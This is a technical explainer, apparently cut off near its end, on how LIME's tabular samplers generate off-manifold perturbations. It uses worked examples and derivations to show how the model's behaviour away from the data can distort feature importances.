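# LIME explanations drawn from inputs where the model is undefined

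## How LIME works and what it means for a model to be undefined

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model without looking inside the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. In their opening example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME returns a short list of symptoms, with sneezing and headache counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counting against it. A doctor can then compare the list with her medical knowledge. In the survey *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) found 21,343 papers citing LIME by January 2025 and noted its use in healthcare, finance and manufacturing.

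LIME treats the model as a black box, a function f that takes an input and returns a number. It needs nothing else from f, so it works as readily on a random forest as on a neural network. The drawback is that LIME has to probe f with inputs it makes up. With tabular data, many of these inputs combine values that never occur together in reality, and training does not determine what f should return for them. LIME still uses f's outputs on these inputs to build the explanation.

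### The procedure

Suppose a model estimates yearly income from age, years of schooling and a few other columns, and someone wants to know why it returned $60,000 for a 22-year-old with 16 years of schooling. The 22-year-old's row is the instance, x.

LIME begins by making perturbed samples, often several thousand artificial inputs that keep some of the instance's values and replace others. It deletes words from a sentence and greys out patches of a photograph. For a table, it replaces values with new ones drawn one feature at a time. According to the chapter *LIME* in Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, it draws them from a normal distribution with the feature's own mean and standard deviation, which ignores correlation between features (the actual software has a few more rules). *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists this neglect of dependencies among LIME's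 limitations.

LIME then runs the black-box model on each perturbed sample z and records the output f(z). This step doesn't use true incomes, because the goal is to learn about f. LIME can query f as often as needed, and f returns a number for any row in the right format.

A sample that resembles the instance should count for more than one that does not, so LIME gives each sample a kernel weight:

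πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is a distance, and the kernel width σ sets how fast the weight falls as D grows. The weight is about 0.37 at a distance of σ and below 0.02 at 2σ.

Finally, LIME fits the surrogate g, a simple model that predicts the recorded outputs from a handful of features. The surrogate is usually linear, and its coefficients are the local importances the user sees. For a numerical column, each coefficient typically refers to a range of values. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) gives the example "feature 3 being between 1.5 and 7.8".

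Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

The explanation ξ(x) is the surrogate that makes the bracket as small as possible, out of a family G of models simple enough to show to a person. The loss L measures how badly g imitates f near x. For linear surrogates it is a weighted sum of squared errors over all the perturbed samples:

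L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The symbol z′ is a simplified version of the sample z, a string of ones and zeros that marks which of the instance's features z has kept. The term Ω(g) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for surrogates that use at most K features and to infinity for all others, so in practice the user chooses K. Solving the problem exactly would take too long, so they pick K features with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the weights of those K by ordinary least squares.

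The formula contains no real data. It sums over the samples LIME generated, and πₓ measures how close each sample is to the instance, not how plausible it is. If LIME lowers the twenty-two-year-old's age to seventeen, the new row is close to the original by any ordinary distance, but it describes someone who started school at age one.

### Where real inputs lie

If we plot people from a census with age on the horizontal axis and years of schooling on the vertical axis, the points fill a wedge under a slanted line. The area above the line is empty because children start school at about five and a year of schooling takes a year. The data distribution is the probability distribution from which such points come. Its density at a point reflects how common people with that age and schooling are.

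| Age | Years of schooling | Density |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | high |
| 40 | 12 | high |
| 40 | 26 | very low, though such people may exist |
| 9 | 16 | zero |

The values in the last row are common separately, since many people are nine and many have sixteen years of schooling. Their joint density, the density of the pair, is zero, but a sampler that handles one column at a time has no access to it. Suppose 15 per cent of a population are under fifteen and 30 per cent have at least fifteen years of schooling. Independent draws would combine the two in 4.5 per cent of cases, or 225 out of 5,000 perturbed samples, while a real census would have none. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows the same problem in an older technique that measures a feature's importance by shuffling its column. The data lie close to the diagonal of a square, while the points sent to the model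 fill the whole square.

Columns can depend on one another much more tightly than age and schooling do. If the census also includes year of birth, then age plus year of birth must equal the year of the survey, give or take one. The rows now lie on a thin sheet in three-dimensional space, and almost any change to age or year of birth alone moves a row off it. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) generalize this in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. If d hidden quantities generate n features with little noise, the features must satisfy n − d equations, and the data manifold is the surface on which all the equations hold. The term is also used more loosely for any region that contains nearly all real inputs, such as the wedge in the census. Inputs outside the manifold are called off-manifold or out-of-distribution.

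In theory, the border encloses the support of the distribution, the set of points where the density is above zero. But Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022) point out in *Variable importance without impossible data* that there is no reliable way to find exactly where the support ends, although algorithms can flag individual points as out of distribution. Anyone who wants to keep LIME's samples on the manifold therefore has to estimate it first.

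### Three meanings of "undefined"

People who call a model undefined at some input may mean that it stops with an error instead of returning a prediction, because a column is missing or a category was not in the training data. Frye and colleagues use the word this way when they call a model "undefined on partial input". They are discussing Shapley values, another way of dividing a prediction among features, but the remark also applies to LIME. To measure how much schooling contributes to a prediction, one would ideally remove schooling from the input, but f cannot process a row with a missing value. The explanation method therefore fills in some other value, and f returns an ordinary-looking number with no error to reveal the problem.

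The number a model returns may be one that no training data constrained, and this sense of "undefined" matters most for LIME. In a hypothetical census, children earn nothing, adults without a degree earn $30,000 and adults with one earn $60,000. Two different decision trees can fit this data perfectly. One splits first on age, predicts zero for children, and splits only the adults on schooling. The other splits first on schooling, predicts $60,000 for graduates, and splits only the rest on age. The trees give the same predictions for everyone in the census, but for a nine-year-old graduate the first returns zero and the second $60,000. More census data would not help to choose between them, because training compares predictions only with rows that exist.

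This applies to any model, not only trees. Frye and colleagues observe that adding an expression that equals zero on all real inputs, such as age plus year of birth minus survey year, produces a new model that behaves identically on the data and differently elsewhere. Ordinary training can also leave a model's behavior away from the data undetermined. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a way to train several models that perform about equally well on familiar data but diverge on unfamiliar data, and uses the number of such models to measure how far the learning problem is from having a unique solution.

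Where the training data do not constrain a model's output, the architecture, the regularisation and the order of a tree's splits still help determine it. The output is sometimes correct, as when a linear model extends a relationship that really is linear, but the data cannot confirm this. *Predicting is not Understanding* warns that good performance out of distribution may be accidental and rest on hidden assumptions.

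"Undefined" can also mean that the question itself has no correct answer, such as what a nine-year-old with sixteen years of schooling earns. Mase and colleagues collect similar cases that arise when a method mixes values from different records, including people who finished high school before they were born and patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, giving retired children as an example of the "impossible data" that shuffled columns produce.

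A model's outputs are nearly always unconstrained for impossible inputs, because nobody can collect training data about them. But outputs can also be unconstrained for possible inputs. The training set may include no forty-year-old with twenty-six years of schooling, even though a researcher could find out such a person's income. Conversely, a table full of typing errors can firmly constrain a model's outputs for people who cannot exist. Unconstrained outputs harm LIME's explanations whether the input is possible or impossible. An output will be called "undefined" when the model returns a number that neither the data nor the task has settled.

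Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the word in much this way in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey from July. They write that a model's prediction at off-manifold inputs is "undefined in a deeper sense", because training never covered such inputs and the model is extrapolating. Their table of failure modes lists LIME among the methods affected and gives the cause as f being undefined outside the support of the data distribution. This makes sense as a statement about evidence, meaning that f has a value at those inputs but the data provide no evidence that the value is correct. Read literally, it is too strong, since the survey introduces f as a function on the whole input space.

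The survey addresses perturbation methods in general, and the problem also occurs outside tables. *LIME-LLM* (2026) describes it in text, where LIME deletes words, turning "The movie was bad" into "movie bad", and passes the fragment to a classifier trained on natural sentences.

### Fidelity, and fidelity to what

A surrogate is usually judged by its fidelity, meaning how closely its outputs match those of the black-box model. *ABLE* (2025) defines fidelity over the immediate vicinity of the instance, and Ribeiro and colleagues likewise require an explanation to be "locally faithful". Measuring fidelity requires a set of inputs on which to compare g with f, and the perturbed samples are the obvious choice because f's outputs for them have already been computed. Ribeiro and colleagues propose estimating faithfulness on these samples. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated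 LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which applies LIME to energy systems, also uses the perturbed neighbourhood to compute R², the share of the variation in f's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. It takes a high R² to mean that LIME's coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well, which follows only if the neighbourhood resembles the inputs that the model will receive in use.

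The two trees show how the inference can fail. Suppose a simplified LIME samples all four combinations of child or adult with graduate or non-graduate, equally often and with equal weight, and fits a linear surrogate to each tree. For the tree that splits first on age, the surrogate assigns $45,000 to being an adult and $15,000 to having a degree. For the tree that splits first on schooling, these figures are reversed. R² is 0.91 for both. Yet the trees give identical predictions for real people, and a linear rule that assigns $30,000 to being an adult and $30,000 to having a degree reproduces those predictions exactly. The surrogates disagree only because the least-squares fit includes made-up incomes for child graduates, with the same weight as all the others. These incomes determine which feature ranks first, although the model will never be used on a child graduate. Giving more weight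 to samples near an adult graduate changes the figures but does not remove the reversal. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) object that off-manifold Shapley explanations depend on model behaviour that may be "irrelevant for all practical purposes".

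## What the LIME software samples

The two census trees differ only on child graduates, so LIME explains them differently only because it includes child graduates in the data it fits. The number it includes depends on its sampler. Ribeiro released the Python package lime in 2016, the same year as the paper, and several other libraries now wrap it. The package's code for tables contains three samplers, and two settings determine which one runs.

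### The three samplers

By default LIME makes 5,000 rows for each explanation. The first is the instance itself and the other 4,999 are perturbed samples.

The default sampler cuts each numerical column of the training data at its quartiles, making four bins that each hold about a quarter of the rows. For every perturbed sample, it picks a bin in each column at random, in proportion to the bin's share of the training data. The black-box model needs an actual number, so LIME then draws one from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the training values in that bin, truncated to the bin's range.

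Suppose the cuts in the census are at 20, 40 and 60 for age and at 8, 12 and 15 for years of schooling. The 22-year-old with 16 years of schooling is in the second age bin and the top schooling bin. For one perturbed sample, LIME might pick the lowest age bin and the top schooling bin, and then draw the values 14 and 17. The black-box model receives a 14-year-old with 17 years of schooling. The surrogate receives only the pair (0, 1), which means that the sample is outside the instance's age bin but inside its schooling bin. About 312 samples, or one in sixteen, combine the lowest age bin with the top schooling bin, which is impossible for a real person if school starts at five.

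These draws do not depend on the instance. LIME would use the same distribution to explain a 70-year-old who never went to school, and only the coding into ones and zeros would change. A one means that the sample is in the same bin as the instance, even if its value differs. A 38-year-old with 20 years of schooling is in the same two bins as the 22-year-old, so the surrogate receives the same input for both. LIME therefore reports importances for ranges of values. Users can replace the quartiles with deciles, or with bins that a small decision tree finds from the training labels.

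If the user turns discretisation off, LIME switches to a global Gaussian sampler. For each column it draws a standard normal number, multiplies it by the column's standard deviation in the training data and adds the column's mean. Molnar's textbook chapter describes this sampler. LIME then fits the surrogate to the numbers themselves, in units of standard deviations, and the surrogate's coefficients are slopes.

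The third sampler runs when discretisation is off and a second setting, sample_around_instance, is on. LIME then centres the samples on the instance instead of the training mean. It still uses the standard deviation of the whole training set, so the samples are as spread out as the training data. If ages in the census have a standard deviation of 23 years, about one in six of the samples around the 22-year-old has a negative age.

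| Sampler | discretize_continuous | sample_around_instance | How LIME draws a numerical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartile (default) | on | has no effect | random quartile, then a truncated normal inside it |
| Global Gaussian | off | off | normal with the training mean and standard deviation |
| Centred Gaussian | off | on | normal with the instance's value as its mean and the training standard deviation |

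All three samplers treat the columns as independent. In the default mode, for example, a user can supply summary statistics instead of having LIME compute them from the training data. LIME's documentation says these must contain means, standard deviations, minimums, maximums, and the values of each feature with their frequencies. Each statistic describes a single column and not how two columns vary together, so a sampler that runs on them has no information to rule out a nine-year-old with a degree.

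The same documentation lists a newer alternative to Gaussian draws, Latin hypercube sampling. This method divides each column's distribution into as many equally likely slices as there are samples and draws one value from each slice. It covers each column more evenly than Gaussian draws do, but it still pairs values from different columns at random, so it produces the same impossible combinations.

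### The cloud around the instance

Many descriptions of LIME place its samples around the instance. LIME's README still contained the sentence "We sample instances around X" in August 2026. The comments in XAI-Lib's *Source code for xailib.explainers.lime_explainer* describe a neighbourhood of perturbed samples "around the instance to explain", and InterpretML's *Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations* describes LIME as "perturbing any individual datapoint". People often picture this as a Gaussian cloud centred on the instance.

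For tabular data, that description fits only the centred Gaussian sampler, which runs only if the user changes two defaults by turning on sample_around_instance and turning off discretisation. The code checks sample_around_instance only when discretisation is off, so a user who changes only that setting still gets the quartile sampler, with no warning.

The package's documentation is also confusing. Its summary of the table explainer describes the global Gaussian sampler, which takes normal draws and rescales them with the training means and standard deviations, but the defaults listed beneath it select quartiles. An older documentation page has the same summary and no sample_around_instance setting. Describing LIME as perturbing the instance fits text and images better, since there LIME starts from the instance and removes pieces of it. According to the chapter *LIME and Sampling*, sampling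 in LIME was originally meant to perturb the original data.

LIME's default sampler draws from the full range of every column, so it can combine the lowest ages with the most years of schooling, however far the instance is from either. This makes the off-manifold problem more serious than it would be if the sampler stayed close to the instance. An off-manifold sample would then be only slightly implausible, such as a person a little too young for her schooling.

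### How many samples leave the data

The simplest test case is a table with two columns that are always equal, such as the same temperature recorded twice. In every real row, the two values fall in the same quartile. LIME picks a quartile for each column separately, so the two match with probability one quarter. The other 75 per cent of samples have mismatched quartiles, which no real row has. With deciles, the figure rises to 90 per cent.

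Even the samples that match are rarely correct, because LIME draws the two values independently within the quartile. The 75 per cent figure leaves out these smaller errors. If a table has five such pairs, independent of one another, a sample matches in all five with probability (1/4)⁵, or about 5 samples in 5,000.

Real columns are seldom exact copies, so a high correlation is a fairer test. Take two standard normal features, z₁ and z₂, with a correlation of 0.95. Plotted against each other, they form a long narrow ridge along the diagonal. It helps to measure position along the ridge by u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and position across it by v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. The ellipse that holds 99 per cent of the real data is then

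u²/1.95 + v²/0.05 ≤ 9.21

The denominators are the variances of the real data in the two directions. Across the ridge, the real data have a standard deviation of only √0.05, or about 0.22.

The global Gaussian sampler matches each feature's mean and standard deviation but draws the features independently, and its samples have a standard deviation of 1 both along and across the ridge. The ellipse extends at most 0.68 on either side of the ridge's centre line, and a standard normal variable falls outside that range about half the time. Because the ellipse also narrows towards its ends, about 51 per cent of LIME's samples fall outside it, compared with 1 per cent of real data.

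A table with ten features is small by current standards. If its features form five correlated pairs of this kind, independent of one another, a sample falls inside all five ellipses with probability 0.49⁵, or about 3 per cent. The other 97 per cent of samples fall outside at least one ellipse, compared with 5 per cent of real rows.

Centring the samples on the instance does not help. If the instance is exactly at the mean, the centred and global Gaussian samplers are identical. If it is two standard deviations above the mean on both features, the samples are centred near the end of the ridge, and about two thirds of them fall outside the ellipse.

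These shares depend heavily on how strongly the columns are correlated. For a single pair, the global Gaussian sampler puts about 19 per cent of its samples outside the ellipse at a correlation of 0.8, but only about 4 per cent at 0.5. The problem may therefore be small for tables with weakly related columns. The ellipse measures only how rare a sample is under the data distribution, not whether the black-box model behaves badly on it.

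### Why the kernel rarely helps

The kernel weight might seem to solve the problem, since it reduces the influence of distant samples. In the software, the weight is

πₓ(z) = exp(−D²/(2w²)), with w = 0.75√p

where D is the distance between the sample and the instance and p is the number of features. (This is the earlier formula with σ = w√2.) Putting the default width into the exponent gives

πₓ(z) = exp(−(D²/p)/1.125)

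The weight therefore depends on D²/p, the average squared difference per feature. LIME uses a wider kernel for tables with more columns, so extra columns do not make the fit more local.

With the quartile sampler, LIME uses the ones and zeros to compute the distance, so D² is the number of features whose bin differs from the instance's. A sample that differs in every feature has D² = p and the lowest possible weight, exp(−1/1.125), or 0.41, compared with 1 for a copy of the instance. A typical sample differs in three quarters of its features and has a weight of 0.51.

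Weighting has very little effect on the two equal columns. Mismatched rows make up 75 per cent of the samples and carry 74 per cent of the total weight.

Setting a narrower kernel makes the problem worse. Samples that stay in both of the instance's bins give the surrogate only the model's output there. Estimating the effect of a change requires samples that have left at least one bin. The nearest of these have left exactly one, and all of them are impossible because the columns are always equal. Among samples that have left at least one bin, 80 per cent are mismatched. These mismatched samples carry 84 per cent of the group's weight under the default kernel and 93 per cent if the user halves the width.

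With the centred Gaussian sampler, D² is the sum of p squared standard normal numbers, which averages p, so a typical weight is again 0.41. The global Gaussian sampler gives lower weights, typically about 0.17 for an instance as far from the mean as most training rows. But lowering the weight of every sample changes the fit little, because the fit depends mainly on differences between weights.

When the samples are Gaussian, multiplying their density by the kernel gives another normal density, narrower by the factor w/√(1 + w²). The weighted fit is therefore equivalent to an unweighted fit on a narrower cloud of samples. The default kernel narrows the cloud by 27 per cent with two features, 8 per cent with ten, and less than 1 per cent with a hundred. With several features and the global Gaussian sampler, the centre of the weighted cloud is also closer to the average training row than to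 the instance.

The kernel makes a visible difference in tables with very few columns. For a single pair of features with a correlation of 0.95 and an instance at the mean, 51 per cent of the samples fall outside the ellipse, but they carry 36 per cent of the weight. For five such pairs, 97 per cent of the samples fall outside at least one ellipse, and they carry 96 per cent of the weight.

A user could in principle shrink the kernel until the cloud fits inside the ridge, but the perturbed samples would then have so little weight that LIME would have almost nothing from which to estimate a slope. With ten features, the user would have to reduce w from 2.4 to about 0.2 to get a cloud with a standard deviation of 0.2, roughly the thickness of the real data. The average weight of a perturbed sample would then be about one ten-millionth. The instance, which LIME includes in the fit with a weight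 of 1, would typically outweigh all 4,999 perturbed samples together.

Whatever its width, the kernel gives equal weight to two samples at the same distance from the instance, even if one lies along the ridge among real data and the other off it, where there is no data.

The R² that LIME returns with the coefficients cannot reveal the problem, because the software computes it from the same samples and weights. For the two equal columns, impossible rows carry 74 per cent of the weight.

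### Categorical features

LIME handles categorical columns, such as country or occupation, the same way in all three modes. It draws a category at random according to its frequency in the training data, and gives the surrogate a one if the category matches the instance's and a zero otherwise. Every value it draws therefore occurs in the data, but the combinations are again unconstrained. If a table has ten equally common countries in one column and their capitals in another, 90 per cent of the samples pair a country with the wrong capital.

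The user has to specify which columns are categorical. If a column codes occupations as whole numbers and the user does not declare it, LIME treats the codes as quantities. It may then query the black-box model with an occupation code of 2.7, which matches no occupation.

Many models need categories in one-hot form, with a separate column of zeros and ones for each category. A real row has a one in exactly one of these columns. If the user passes these columns to LIME, it samples each of them independently. With ten equally common categories, 39 per cent of the samples belong to exactly one category, 35 per cent to none and 26 per cent to two or more. The user can avoid this particular error by passing the original column to LIME and converting the samples just before they reach the model.

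### The R package

The R package lime (Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty, 2022) is a separate implementation that offers three ways to sample a numerical column. By default, it divides the values into four bins at the quartiles, picks a bin according to its frequency and draws a value from that bin. If the user turns binning off, the package estimates the column's density from the training data, in effect by smoothing its histogram, and draws from that estimate. The user can also choose a normal distribution with the column's mean and standard deviation.

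The density option can still produce off-manifold samples because it estimates the density of each column separately and has no effect on how columns combine. Within a column, it does improve on the normal distribution. Incomes, for instance, keep their long upper tail, whereas a normal distribution would produce many negative incomes. The default bins also fail the test of two equal columns, placing 75 per cent of the samples in mismatched quartiles, as the Python package does.

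The research notes *02 understanding lime* suggest measuring proximity with the Gower distance, which divides the difference in each column by that column's range and averages the results. Like the Python kernel, it depends only on how a sample differs from the instance, not on whether the sample's values form a plausible combination.

### Settings in current use

The developers of the Python package have long known that its sampling needs work. The wish list in their guide for contributors includes finding "better ways to sample around a data point for tabular data", and gives two examples. One is to sample columns from the training set as if they were independent, which would give realistic values within each column but leave every mismatch described above. The other is "some form of conditional sampling", which would address the impossible combinations by making the value LIME draws for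 one column depend on the values in the others.

The wish is still on the list, and development has nearly stopped. According to repository statistics, LIME had no commits and no activity on reported issues in the 90 days before August 2025, and its last version tag dates from April 2020. The package is still popular, with about 217,000 downloads in the month before September 2025. The latest code covered by the repository statistics still samples each column separately.

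Wrappers can make the defaults worse. DIANNA is a library that offers several explanation methods through one interface. By default, its *Source code for lime_tabular* keeps LIME's quartile sampler but sets the kernel width to 25, whereas LIME's own default for a table with ten features would be 2.4. At a width of 25, a sample that differs from the instance in all ten features still has a weight of 0.99, so the kernel has almost no effect and the surrogate becomes a global fit. The number may come from LIME's text explainer, which also defaults to 25 but multiplies the distances by 100 before computing the weights.

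Researchers who evaluate LIME may also use other implementations. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared LIME with two other methods on 32 datasets in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, and describe LIME as generating samples "around the instance of interest". They scored the explanations with the Quantus library, which they chose partly because it works directly with Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch. Captum has its own version of LIME and lets the user supply the sampling function. A function that adds independent Gaussian noise to the instance would reproduce the centred Gaussian sampler, with the noise level replacing the training standard deviation.

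Results from one implementation therefore may not carry over to another, and a benchmark of "LIME" is hard to interpret unless it states the sampler and the kernel width. The datasets in this benchmark would be difficult for any of the samplers above. They have 93 features on average, and with that many features the Python package's default kernel narrows a Gaussian cloud by less than 1 per cent. Pereira and colleagues also converted the categorical features to one-hot columns, and independent Gaussian noise would turn those zeros and ones into fractions that no real row contains.

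## What the mathematics shows about model values away from the data

LIME's samples are random, so two runs on the same instance give slightly different importances. With more samples, the difference shrinks and each importance approaches a fixed value that depends only on the sampler, the kernel and the black-box model. Algebra gives this value and how much of it comes from model outputs that the data never constrained.

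### The limit with many samples

With unlimited samples, LIME's weighted sum of squared errors becomes an average over the sampling distribution. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) writes LIME in this form. Let q be the sampling density multiplied by the kernel weight and rescaled so that it totals one. A weighted fit on LIME's samples is then the same as an unweighted fit on samples from q. Without the penalty and the feature selection, the surrogate's coefficients are

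b = Cov_q(z)⁻¹ Cov_q(z, f(z))

The first factor is the inverse of the features' covariance matrix under q, and the second is the vector of covariances between each feature and the model's output. Their product is the standard formula for regression slopes.

It simplifies further because LIME's samplers draw each column independently and the kernel is a product with one factor per column. The columns therefore stay independent under q, the covariance matrix is diagonal, and each coefficient has its own formula:

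b_j = Cov_q(z_j, f(z)) / Var_q(z_j)

The formula for q uses only single-column statistics of the data distribution, which in the Gaussian modes are just the mean and standard deviation, so it does not include the correlation between age and schooling.

Leaving out the penalty and the feature selection has little effect on the analysis. Dropping one feature from a regression on independent columns does not change the other coefficients, so feature selection mostly affects which importances the user sees. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* reports that LIME's default penalty makes virtually no difference with 5,000 samples, unless the kernel is narrow.

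### Average slopes

In the Gaussian modes, measure every feature in standard deviations from its training mean. Since the kernel turns the normal cloud of samples into a narrower one, q is normal too, with the same variance in every direction:

s² = w²/(1 + w²)

Here w is the kernel width. A result called Stein's lemma states that if z is normal with this variance and f is smooth, then

Cov_q(z_j, f(z)) = s² · E_q[∂f/∂z_j]

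The proof is an integration by parts, which works because the derivative of a normal density is the density itself times −(z_j − m_j)/s², where m_j is the mean. Dividing by the variance leaves

b_j = E_q[∂f/∂z_j]

LIME's importance for a feature is the average slope of f in that feature over a Gaussian cloud that is round even if the real data form a thin ridge.

A decision tree's output changes only in jumps, but the covariance formula still applies. If f jumps by J wherever z_j passes a threshold t, the jump adds J times the density of z_j under q at t, whether or not any real rows lie near the jump.

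The cloud's position depends on the mode. With the centred sampler it sits on the instance x. With the global sampler it sits at

x/(1 + w²)

For ten features, LIME's default width gives w² = 5.625, so the centre of its weighted sample is only 15 per cent of the way from the training mean to the instance. The figure is 47 per cent for two features and less than 2 per cent for a hundred. Suppose the model is f(z) = z₁² in a table with ten features. At an instance two standard deviations above the mean, the slope is 4, but LIME's coefficient is 0.6. The error arises because LIME describes the model near the average row. It does not depend on undefined outputs, since f could be correct everywhere. If the data form a ring, the average row is in the empty middle.

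In *Explaining the Explainer*, the first theoretical analysis of LIME, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) found the same shifted centre. They studied a version that draws Gaussian samples and then sorts them into quantile boxes. For a linear f, they proved that the importances are proportional to the true slopes, but also that an important feature can vanish from the explanation at some kernel widths, when the instance's box is symmetric about the shifted centre. They thought it "not so important" to sample from the data distribution because the samples only have to explore f near the instance, which is reasonable if f's values there are meaningful.

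Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved the average-slope result for a simplified LIME centred on the instance, with no kernel, penalty or bins. They showed that this version converges to the same explanation as SmoothGrad, which adds noise to an input many times and averages the model's gradients. The result carries over to LIME's centred mode with variance s². Their theorem allows any invertible covariance matrix, so a sampler that copied the correlations in the data would also return an average slope, but over a cloud of points shaped like the data.

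Nearby instances also provably get similar explanations if the slopes of the model f are bounded. This stability is useful, but it isn't evidence that the data support the explanation, because a model with the same arbitrary slope everywhere would get perfectly stable importances.

### The default mode

With the quartile sampler, the surrogate receives only ones and zeros. The formula for b_j then becomes a difference between two averages:

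b_j = E_q[f(z) | z′_j = 1] − E_q[f(z) | z′_j = 0]

LIME averages f over the samples that share the instance's bin in column j and subtracts the average over those that do not. Garreau and von Luxburg's closed forms in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* reduce to this difference. They checked their predictions against LIME with 5,000 samples and ten or twenty features, and the two agreed closely. (They give the default kernel width as √(0.75p), where the software has 0.75√p, but the difference above holds for any width.)

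Each average runs over every combination of the other columns, including the impossible ones. This produces the $45,000 and $15,000 for the census tree that splits first on age. Adults average $45,000 and children nothing, so being an adult gets $45,000. Graduates average $30,000, because half of the graduates in the sample are children with no income. Non-graduates average $15,000, so being a graduate gets the difference, $15,000.

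For trees in general, the closed forms weight each leaf by the share of LIME's samples that land in it, regardless of how many training rows it contains. If a leaf has five rows in one corner and a large empty area, samples that land in the empty area still add to its weight.

Garreau and von Luxburg also found what they call artifacts, in which LIME gives a feature a large importance even though the model f, a tree, is completely flat around the instance. This can happen if f has a bump elsewhere in the same bin of that feature. The kernel measures distance by counting mismatched bins, so with two features, even a distant bump of this kind is only one mismatch from the instance. Garreau and von Luxburg note that such alignments are less common with many features.

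One mathematical guarantee for LIME is that it gives similar importances to two models with similar outputs. Similarity here is measured by the largest gap between the models anywhere in the box spanned by the columns' ranges, including corners that contain no data. The guarantee therefore does not cover two models that agree on every real row but differ elsewhere in the box.

### Two identical columns

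Return to the table that records the same temperature twice, so that x₁ = x₂ in every row, and let the quantity to predict be x₁ itself. Consider the models

f(x) = x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂)

The model f = x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂) predicts perfectly for any constant c, because x₁ = x₂ on every real row. But f also equals (1 + c)x₁ − c·x₂, which is linear, so the linear surrogate that LIME's Gaussian modes fit to it gives importances of exactly 1 + c and −c for every instance.

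| c | Importance of x₁ | Importance of x₂ | Added mean squared error at correlation 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.002 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | −3 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 11 | −10 | 0.2 |

The last column is for two thermometers that almost agree. If both columns have variance 1 and correlation ρ, the difference x₁ − x₂ has variance 2(1 − ρ), so the extra term adds 2c²(1 − ρ) to the mean squared error. With c = 3 and a correlation of 0.999, this is 0.018, less than 2 per cent of the target's variance. An increase this small would be easy to miss in a test score, but the same term changes the second thermometer from irrelevant to strongly negative in the explanation.

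The surrogate's R² is 1 for every c, so a fidelity check does not reveal a problem. The default mode multiplies both importances by the same factor, about 1.8 for an instance in the top quartile of a normally distributed column. With c = 3, the importances become roughly 7.3 and −5.5.

A smaller neighbourhood would not help either, because f has slopes of 1 + c and −c at the instance itself. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, an earlier version of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) wrote that LIME does not suffer from extrapolation because it uses the model's behavior close to real data. Even if the software's samples stayed that close, the importances would still contain c.

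LIME has not made a mistake about f as a function. Anyone who changes the second column alone and runs the model will see the output move by −c per unit. The mistake is to read this as an account of why the model makes its predictions for real rows, where c has no effect at all. (Sampling only rows with x₁ = x₂ does not settle the matter, since no regression can then separate the columns.)

A large negative importance is not a sign of this problem. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus sensor noise, x₂ records the noise alone, and the target is the signal. The right model is x₁ − x₂, and the data determine both coefficients, although x₂ on its own is unrelated to the target. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* notes that LIME can give such variables importance. Whether they deserve it is debatable, but in this case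 the negative coefficient removes the noise from predictions on rows in the data.

### Which constant training picks

The size of c depends on how the model was trained. If a linear model is trained by gradient descent on data where x₁ = x₂, every update changes both coefficients by the same amount, so their difference, 1 + 2c, keeps its random starting value. If the starting coefficients are standard normal, c will usually fall between about −1.9 and 0.9. This range excludes the more extreme rows of the table but includes values that reverse which column ranks first. A ridge penalty, which favours small coefficients, would give c = −0.5 and split the credit equally between the columns.

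Larger values can arise when the columns are near copies and the target is noisy. With a correlation of 0.999, noise as large as the signal and 100 rows, the least-squares estimate of c has a standard error of about 2.2. With 10,000 rows, the standard error falls to 0.22. Adding data therefore slowly removes the problem when the columns are near copies, but not when they are exact copies.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a similar result for ReLU neural networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. If the training data lie on a flat surface inside the input space, training never changes the part of the first layer's weights that points away from the surface. That part stays random and gives the network a slope off the surface. When half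 the units are active and half of all directions lead off the surface, the slope is at least 0.35 with high probability.

The theorem assumes that only the first layer is trained. It also needs many redundant directions, because the probability it guarantees is only 6 per cent with one direction and over 99 per cent with a hundred. Melamed and colleagues also showed that smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights reduce these slopes, so a developer has some control over them.

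Since the slopes come from the starting weights, retraining should change them. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) builds on this work and argues that two networks trained the same way on the same data distribution will have almost uncorrelated gradients in directions that point away from the data. If so, the importances LIME assigns would partly depend on the random seed.

*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) gives a classification problem that a network can solve with no test errors even though its gradient points straight off the data manifold for half of the observations. The problem was constructed to demonstrate this, so it shows that ordinary training can produce such gradients, but not how often it does.

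### When off-manifold samples do no harm

The average-slope formula also shows when the samples' location doesn't matter. Let α be the share of q that lies off the manifold. Then

b_j = (1 − α) · (average slope on the data) + α · (average slope off the data)

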